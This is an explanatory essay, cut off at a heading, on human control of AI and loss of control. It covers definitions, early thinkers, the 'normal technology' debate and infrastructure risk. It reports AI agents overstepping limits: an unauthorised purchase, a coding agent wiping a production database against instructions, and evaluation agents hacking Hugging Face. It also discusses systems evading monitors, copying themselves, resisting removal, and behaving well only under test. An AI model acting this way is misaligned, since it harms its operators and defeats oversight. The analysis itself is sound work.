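# Human control of present-day AI and the prospect of losing it

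## What it means to control an AI system and to lose control of it

Human control of an AI system is people's ability to direct it, see what it does, correct it and stop it. Loss of control, in its stricter common sense, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Mathematicians raised the prospect in the early years of computing, but lawmakers and security services have taken it up only recently. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify and report loss-of-control incidents, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a risk they must assess (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Apollo Research, 2025). In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that his agency had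 to think about autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight, though he added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" (quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate).

Present-day AI systems run on models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers by running a training process that adjusts them over a huge quantity of examples, rather than by writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, so its definitions are a sensible place to start.

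An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can plan and take actions, such as running code or using websites, as well as answer questions. This matters for control because a person can catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent has often already acted by the time anyone reads about its mistake. Developers therefore try models out first in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment where mistakes should not affect anything real.

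Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise, neither of which requires the system to be malicious or conscious. First, a developer may reward a stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

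Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but that people might also control an unaligned one if their safeguards were good enough.

### Four abilities that can come apart

In 2025 a user told Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and Operator bought it. Stix and colleagues use the case as an example of a minor failure and say that OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent before irreversible steps, including purchases.

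The user in this case had the four abilities to different degrees. The user failed to direct the agent, which went beyond a plain instruction. Seeing what it had done was easier, since a purchase leaves a receipt, and a user can normally stop an agent by closing it. It is doubtful that the user could correct the agent. The user can reword the request and perhaps return the goods, but whatever made the agent act without asking lies in the model's parameters. Only the developer can retrain those, and the developer had already trained the agent to ask.

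Suppose instead that an agent places two hundred orders a night for a shop, all within its instructions, and that the owner can switch it off at any moment but never reads the orders. The owner can direct and stop the agent but does not see what it is doing, and so has no way of knowing when to stop it.

Even "direct" control can mean several things. Uuk and colleagues adopt a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes systems that follow orders literally, systems that apply common sense to an order, systems that work out what the person probably wants, and systems that act without orders, doing what they calculate people would approve of. Literal obedience is dangerous because orders leave so much out, and it is sometimes impossible, since no system can fully obey the order "Disobey me". But each step away from it gives the system more room for interpretation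 and makes its behaviour harder to predict. On this account, people give up some control in order to have an assistant that understands them, and the argument is over how much control to give up.

### Loss of control and its three conditions

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish these scenarios from the unwanted outputs that present systems already produce, because people would be unable to regain control only if a system had much greater abilities and used them in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight.

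*Sufficient capability.* The system must be able to hide its behaviour from the people and programs that monitor it, plan and act alone in complex settings, and defeat attempts to regain control, for instance by copying itself to other computers. It would need to combine several of these abilities over long periods and outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but were well short of combining them in this way. They also noted that the capabilities were improving fast, so their judgement applies to that date and needs checking against later evidence.

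*A propensity to use the capability harmfully* could come from misalignment, the source that most researchers worry about. It could also come from a person who instructs a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be free of human restrictions.

People must put the system in an *enabling deployment environment*, where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm. This depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what access and permissions people grant. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

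If all three conditions are necessary, preventing any one of them is enough to prevent loss of control, which makes the list useful in practice. But the second condition may be too narrow. Stix and colleagues argue that once AI systems have enough reach, an ordinary malfunction could also set off a loss of control without any misalignment, and that such malfunctions would still occur after researchers had solved misalignment. Safety engineering provides another reason to think the condition is too narrow. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method used in industries such as aviation. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system within safe bounds, which can happen even when every component works as its designers intended, because the components interact badly.

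### Active and passive loss

The three conditions describe active loss of control, in which an AI system acts to undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising real oversight because they rely on AI, trust it too much or cannot keep up with it. The House of Lords Library lists the usual causes: decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check; "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's answers too much; and competition, which pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. The shop owner with two hundred unread orders is partway to passive loss of control.

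Other writers classify loss of control slightly differently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss from accidental loss. Its accidental cases include a society too dependent on AI to agree to switch it off, and groups of AI systems that compete for energy or money faster than people can intervene. Accounts also differ on how quickly control is lost. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts that early writing on AI safety mostly treated a capable system as either under control or not. Later work describes people gradually dropping out of the processes that govern their lives.

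Active and passive loss of control require different evidence. A laboratory can test whether a model disables a monitoring program, but testing the model will not show whether the employees who should read the monitor's alerts have stopped reading them. Uuk and colleagues' review of 19 experimental studies excludes passive loss, and Bengio and colleagues also discuss only the active kind. A reassuring result from either group therefore provides little evidence about passive loss.

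### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control, so that an unwanted purchase and the extinction of humanity do not go by the same name. They derive the degrees from two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as distinct from standing the fallen ones up again.

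A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples include the Operator purchase and a 2025 case in which a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database, which held the live data its product ran on, after being explicitly told to change nothing.

*Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In a fictional scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. People take the affected systems offline. The AI resists removal, and recovery is slow but eventually succeeds.

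*Strict loss of control* is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. Human extinction is the standard case.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find where the boundaries lie, identified 40 scenarios that met at least one official definition of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government had used to decide when a cyberattack on data is a national-level event. They classified eight scenarios as bounded, four as strict and none as deviations, and inferred that the term "loss of control" does not properly cover deviations.

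The inference is weaker than it appears from the numbers. People who write scenarios about the dangers of advanced AI have little reason to write one about a wiped database, so the absence of small events may reflect what writers find worth imagining. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in the graph. They lacked separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. An AI-driven market crash that regulators halted within the hour would be severe but hardly persistent, and such a graph has no place for it. The three degrees are still useful as a vocabulary, but they are rough as measurements.

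### How AI can be under control on one definition and not on another

A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called loss of control "poorly defined to date". The main dispute is whether people must be unable to regain control for it to count. The EU's code of practice, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, says the risk comes from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition omits the ability to see what a model is doing, and it does not require the loss to last. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

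Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to the case of the wiped database. The company lost control on a literal reading of the EU code, because it could not reliably direct its agent, but not on the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple. They doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include such cases, since the code reserves the term "systemic risk" for things with a significant impact on the European market. They also note that the Safety Report's 2025 wording left it unclear whether a very difficult recovery would count as loss of control. The 2026 wording resolves this by including cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible".

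*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest definition of control, and criticizes most writers on the subject for not defining it at all. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. Control is a matter of degree, and it always belongs to someone in particular at a certain level, so a manager can lose control of a project while the firm keeps control of its business. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when a large volume of AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. On this definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time.

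| Definition | Must control be hard to regain? | Was the wiped database a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, read literally | No | Yes |
| US Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, which includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" | No | Yes, on its face |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, for bounded and strict loss | No, a deviation |
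| Chin and colleagues | No | Yes, for the company, at that level |

So a minister who tells parliament that AI is under control and an engineer who says that her team lost control of an agent last week may both be right. The stricter definition is better for judging when the danger becomes serious. If loss of control began long ago, the term covers both a minor failure at a software company and a national emergency. But an event meets the strict definition only when it is very late to do anything about it. Stix and colleagues concede that control may be lost without anyone being able to say when, and that some small deviations may be early warnings of worse. The sensible course is to reserve "loss of control" for severe cases, call lesser failures "unintended actions", and keep counting them.

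### Turing, Wiener and Good

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast a radio lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing, *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing accepted that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than people. He thought people could conceivably keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that humanity should feel greatly humbled even then (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

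Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why an off switch might not be enough to control a machine. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular assumption that people can always intervene in the workings of a machine they have made. His evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He wrote that such machines therefore escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. The program endangered nobody and anyone could have unplugged it, but its programmer could no longer foresee its moves.

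Wiener worried more about the speed of machines. He argued that people steer by feedback, and he compared a person without it to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no sense of position reaches the brain. A person who has a working off switch but no timely information about the machine is in the same condition, and "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This is the case for counting the ability to see what a machine is doing as part of control. The same worry led Wiener to describe what is now called misalignment, decades before the word was used that way. He argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

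I. J. Good, another mathematician, added a reason to think that the problem could arrive suddenly. In a 1965 passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper reproduce in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, his abstract for *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

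### Three views and the questions that divide them

Present-day opinion falls roughly into three views, which differ over the three conditions. People who hold the first view regard AI as a tool that will stay under human direction for a long time, because they doubt that the necessary capabilities, or any propensity to use them against people, will appear soon. Others think the danger comes from the environment, and that it will grow much more if people connect AI to power grids, finance, computing and defence than if they refrain. A third group thinks that refraining may not be enough. They emphasize the words "or can gain" in the third condition, because a capable enough system could obtain access that nobody gave it.

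Much of this disagreement depends on factual questions. These include whether today's AI systems do what people direct them to do, whether people can still stop a system that misbehaves, and how deeply AI is already built into the systems on which societies depend. The incidents of 2026 are directly relevant to the first question. The hardest question is when a serious loss of control might become possible, and how long before then people would have to begin preparing.

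## The view that AI is a tool and will stay under human direction for a long time

People who regard AI as a tool usually make three claims: AI is still primitive, people direct it, and this will last for a long time. These claims depend on each other less than they seem to. Chess programs have outplayed every human for about twenty years, and nobody has trouble directing them or switching them off. A crude trading program that nobody watches can lose its owner a fortune before anyone stops it. Evidence that AI has become very capable therefore counts against the claim that it is primitive, but does not settle whether people direct it or how long they will.

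Even the popular form of the view does not always assume that AI is weak. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries less that AI will kill everyone than that some people will use it to oppress, hurt and kill others. He relies on the claim that people direct AI. A tool that reliably obeyed a tyrant would be terrible while still being under human control.

### Is AI still primitive?

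In 2015 Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that such robots might come in the far future, but thought nobody could usefully work on the problem so early. A year later Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes a panel of experts every few years, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel saw no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or seemed likely to build one soon. Both statements were reasonable at the time, since the best systems of 2016 could recognise images and play Go, but none could run an errand on a computer. Both also relied on estimates of how far away such machines were, and estimates of that kind go out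 of date as the technology advances.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in late 2025 to found his own company, is probably the best-known sceptic today. He argues that large language models, which underlie today's chatbots and agents, lack a working picture of the physical world, and that making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He expects other designs to reach it eventually, but he is confident that people will still control those machines, because engineers will choose their objectives and build limits into them, and because intelligence does not make a machine want to dominate anyone.

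The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's low opinion of language models. In June 2025 he discussed a finding by Apple researchers that models trained to reason step by step failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that ordinary programs solve easily. But Marcus has also called for strict regulation of AI for years, because he expects people to use unreliable systems for important tasks. His position exposes a tension in the tool view, because AI that is primitive in the sense that it fails unpredictably is harder for people to direct.

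The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, quoted in Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), calls it baseless to say that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. She argues that nobody can list the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than us, and that anyone who could would have built it already. Häggström answers that the same reasoning would rule out predicting any invention before it existed. Another reply is that developers don't need such a list, because they train models rather than write them by hand. Models have now proved several previously unproved theorems, though nobody could list in advance the operations that would prove them.

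Other sceptics ask where the fear of AI came from. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) traces the present debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, particularly Vernor Vinge's writing about a coming "Singularity". This dates the debate several decades too late, since Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Turing discussed switching off clever machines in 1951. Another common charge is that AI companies talk about danger to sell their products or keep out competitors. In reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The survey is a good answer to the charge of salesmanship but weaker evidence about the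 danger itself, since researchers can be sincere and mistaken.

The claim that AI is primitive has held up worst of the three. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) still cited evidence that improvement had slowed. In 2026 models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim remains true only in that AI's abilities are uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended tasks. When leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. That is a real limit, but being unable as yet to write a publishable research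 paper alone does not make a system primitive.

### A version that does not need AI to be weak

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, set out the most developed form of the tool view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They defend the view without claiming that AI is primitive. They call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argue that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present their view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

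Much of the disagreement has been over the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. Prospect's article *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (June 2025) objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's social effects are unpredictable, but say the same of the effects of cars and social media. They add that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Watters (2026) criticizes the word from the opposite side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series of critical perspectives on AI in education, objecting to the rhetoric of calling AI normal at all.

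Proponents of this view argue mainly that a long chain of events lies between an improvement in AI and its effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They also argue that many limits on an AI system's power, such as laws and what people permit, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor grant in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. As they describe it, the worry is that greater capability will give AI systems greater power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and that people will then lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything, tend to doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power, so they work on alignment,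 hoping it will at least not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful. The title of Narayanan's 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, is a fair summary of the distinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this view by pointing to human history. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so improving it also improves what people can do with it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, except at tasks that depend on speed, such as chess. When such a task matters in the real world, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that needs speed, and people stay in charge of the whole system.

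In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critic replies that this is true only because of how the comparison is defined. If a person plus an AI is treated as one unit, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person. The critic draws a parallel with chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" teams of a human and a computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the best computers playing alone. The critic estimates that the human had stopped contributing anything by about 2013. Humans can also be less accurate than AI, as well as slower. Human accuracy at predicting protein structures levelled off at about 40%, while the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

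The critic is right about the unit of comparison, but the chess example does less to undermine the claim that people direct AI. The human on a centaur team can still end the game at any moment, but can no longer tell a good move from a bad one and so has no sound basis for overruling the computer. The critic's other point is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. The most powerful people in the world are not the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and a capable AI system could hire people and other AI systems in the same way. It might then gain power without anyone deciding to grant it.

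Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They specify "against their own interests" because published tests of persuasion ask so little of the subjects, in one case that they give a £20 bonus to charity. The critic counts both predictions as already false or soon to be. That is slightly premature for forecasting, because by the summer of 2026 the best AI forecasters had only matched a team of professionals in a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor meant the forecasting prediction to hold even in a world with far more advanced AI, and it has come close to failing in under two years.

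### Slow adoption

Even a very capable system changes little until people use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect widespread use to take decades. Factory owners waited nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station for large gains from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. The health-software company Epic tried a more complex tool to detect sepsis, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

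The critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong about how different the labour market will look in 2035. But the critic argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting the technology and is not evidence about the technology itself, so a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. That is a fair objection to the word "normal". But slow adoption still matters for control, whatever the technology is like, because it gives people time to notice and correct mistakes.

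A bigger problem is that slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on adoption. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without first reorganising a company around it. Another exception came to light that summer, when hundreds of OpenAI agents that were still under evaluation, and that no customer had adopted, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. This is a substantial correction, since a year earlier they had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

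### Ordinary means of control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most control of AI to come from familiar measures that fall between trusting a well-aligned model to behave and having a person approve every action. They give a small role to these two extremes, which discussions of AI control often swing between. A person who must approve everything soon does so without checking, or else the company loses business to a less careful rival. Among the measures in between, auditors can examine a system before its release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe returns a malfunctioning system to a safe state. A circuit breaker halts it at a set threshold, as in the trading rules that followed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. The principle of "least privilege", from computer security, limits a person or program to the access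 that its task requires.

The 2025 incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database is a useful test of this approach. If the agent had lacked permission to delete live data, it could not have done so, however badly it misunderstood its instructions. Restricting its permissions, an old and simple precaution, would have been enough, but the company had not done it.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally expected most companies to learn such lessons from market forces, with regulation where those fell short. They cited self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledged that social media had gone differently, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Since the incidents of 2026, they have conceded that they were too confident that AI companies would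 take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking.

They had also called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the matter. They thought the risk might well be zero because organisations require a system to work well on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The critic thinks the uncertainty about AI is more like that about nuclear war, which more research cannot remove.

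The argument from small tasks assumes that good conduct in small matters predicts good conduct in large ones. This is a more serious weakness than the asteroid example, because a system that behaved well only during tests would pass all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem. They say developers can detect it by examining the inside of a model and by using other AI systems. Organisations also do not always require a system to prove itself on small tasks first, as the wiped database shows.

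By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had changed their position more than their title suggests. In April 2025 they had claimed that people would stay in control without technical breakthroughs, but now they say that people can stay in control if they invest enough. They hold that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, but that more capable agents will require new research, better tools and changes inside companies. They expect money spent on these to do more good than the same money spent on alignment, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace.

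They also think events have confirmed their belief in gradual change, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. That is somewhat reassuring, but agents that covered their tracks well would be missing from the record, so the record cannot show how common such agents are.

### How much to delegate

In the "normal technology" view, people also choose how much to hand over to AI. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, reject the idea that AI inherently leads to the automation of all work, and want more research on tools that help people and AI work together. The original essay predicted that a growing share of human work would be telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them, much as factory workers went from manual labour to minding machines. In a September 2026 note,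 Narayanan added that even if AI did every task anyone could specify, people would still do the ill-defined work between tasks. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control.

It is not obvious what would stop companies from removing the bottleneck. According to the essay, poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, but this answer depends on the claim that AI is primitive. The check works only while AI's mistakes cost its owner money, so it will weaken as AI becomes more reliable. An owner whose agent places two hundred orders a night without an error has less reason every month to read them. This is how passive loss of control would happen, and audits and alarms are not much help once the people responsible have stopped paying attention to them.

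Narayanan and Kapoor say they left military AI out of their account because it involves secret capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This is a large omission, since armed forces have strong reasons to delegate decisions to fast machines and, unlike companies, have no customers who could leave.

### Resilience or restriction

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) makes the most widely read challenge to the "normal technology" essay on policy. He admires the essay and finds that the economic evidence fits it so far, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. But he thinks AI's dangers, some of which surprise even its developers, could justify extraordinary government measures, including limits on what companies may release.

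Narayanan and Kapoor replied to him in a May 2026 essay. They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They object to such measures mainly on practical grounds. Controls on nuclear weapons work, at great expense, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather governments invested in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their own software. They point out that automated tools for finding such flaws surpassed unaided people years ago, and that defenders learned to use them well.

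They make two admissions that weaken their case. The first is that the US federal government is bad at the patient work by many parties that resilience requires. The second, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2025, is that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever arrived. An open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released. They accept this risk because concentrating AI in a few hands would also do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology. How sensible their policy is therefore depends heavily on whether their forecast is right.

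### The argument from dependence

People who expect control to last sometimes point to AI's dependence on hardware that humans make and maintain. AI runs on chips from a handful of factories, in data centres that consume enormous amounts of electricity, and technicians have to replace the parts that fail. They argue that an AI system that wiped out humanity would soon stop working, so people hold the final means of control even over a system much cleverer than they are.

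The premise is true, and robots will not change it soon. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots at that level would be very far from able to run a chip factory.

The premise supports a more modest conclusion, because an AI system needs the labour of some people rather than the consent of humanity. A power company sells electricity to a data centre without knowing what the computers there are doing, and a system with money could pay for what it needed. People who have come to rely on AI also cannot cut off its electricity without hurting themselves, and in a passive loss of control they would willingly keep supplying it. The argument also assumes that a dangerous system would try to keep itself running, and a malfunctioning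 one might not. The argument gives good reason to doubt that machines could soon do without people, but it does little to rule out a bounded loss of control, which could do great damage even if no machine outlasted the people who made it.

### How long is a long time?

Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that control would last forever. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, the cycle of AI building better AI that Good described. In his September note, he identifies the full version of this process, a closed loop without people,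 as the point where human control could break down, and suggests that governments regulate the loop directly. Some people in the industry expect recursive self-improvement soon. Thompson cites Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who has put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 60%.

Narayanan doubts that even recursive self-improvement would necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute now comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a person can. Theahura sees no reason why it could not, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing any job and train a model on the recordings. This argument does not settle the question of control, because a system able to do every human job might still lack permission to do it. But auditing and overseeing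 AI are human jobs too. If AI comes to do them better than people, the ordinary means of control will consist largely of AI systems checking other AI systems, and it will be hard to say how much control is still human.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recommends separating the direction of change in AI from its speed and scale. Narayanan and Kapoor are now fairly close to their opponents on direction, since they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. The dispute over speed has also narrowed. In the debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for predicting rapid progress, gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, who is more sceptical and whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave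 about 20%. They agreed that the gap between their figures mattered less than the need for a workable plan.

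## The view that danger grows as AI is connected to infrastructure

People can worry about AI in infrastructure without expecting an intelligence explosion, or even a model much better than today's. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The harm an AI system can do depends on what it can reach as well as on how clever it is.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to use AI where more is at stake, and to let it act there with fewer restrictions.
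3. The systems on which a society depends rely on each other, so a failure in one can cause failures in others. Engineers call this a cascading failure.
4. At some point, therefore, an ordinary fault in an AI system is enough to cause a disaster.

The systems in question, known as critical infrastructure, include electricity, water, payments, cloud computing and defence.

Stix and colleagues say they adopt this view for its practical advantage. A company can decide what to connect its AI to even though researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI system escape control and how advanced those capabilities would have to be.

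### Criticality, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk. *Criticality* is the importance of the systems the AI deals with. *Access* means the channels and resources it can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or an account with a cloud provider. *Permissions* are the actions it is authorised to take, such as running code or making payments.

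Suppose a power company uses a model to forecast demand. The setting is critical, but the model can only read meter data and display a number, so an engineer has a chance to notice a mistake before it affects the grid. If the company links the model to its switching equipment, the model gains access. If the company also lets the model open and close circuits without approval, the model has permission, and a mistake could cause a blackout before anyone has reviewed it. A restriction that is stated but not technically enforced offers little protection, as the case of the wiped database shows.

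The risk depends on the task as much as on the organisation using the AI. Stix and colleagues compare a military AI system that transcribes old documents with one that forms part of a targeting system. They call a use high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and if complexity and lack of time would help the malfunction spread. Their list of high-stakes areas contains critical infrastructure, the military and AI research, the last because AI that speeds up AI research could set off very rapid growth in capabilities. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

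### One model in two places

A simple calculation shows how much the surroundings matter. All the figures in it are invented for illustration.

Daily harm = actions per day × share unwanted × share of those uncaught × harm per uncaught action

Suppose that an online shop and a power grid use the same model, which makes mistakes at the same rate in both places.

| | Online shop | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
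| Actions per day | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unwanted actions (0.001%) | 10 | 10 |
| Unwanted actions that nobody catches (10%) | 1 | 1 |
| Harm per uncaught action | $100 | $10 million |
| Average harm per day | $100 | $10 million |

The loss would be minor for the shop, while the grid would lose $3.65 billion a year. Improving the model alone would reduce the grid's losses to the shop's level only if engineers made it 100,000 times more reliable, so that one costly mistake got through about every 274 years.

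An average also doesn't show whether harm is spread over time or concentrated. The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws and may all fail in the same unusual situation. If the grid's 365 uncaught mistakes came one a day, each would cause far less harm than the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use as the lower boundary for loss of control. If they all came on the same afternoon, the total would be well above that boundary, and repair crews would have to deal with them at once.

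### Why permissions tend to grow

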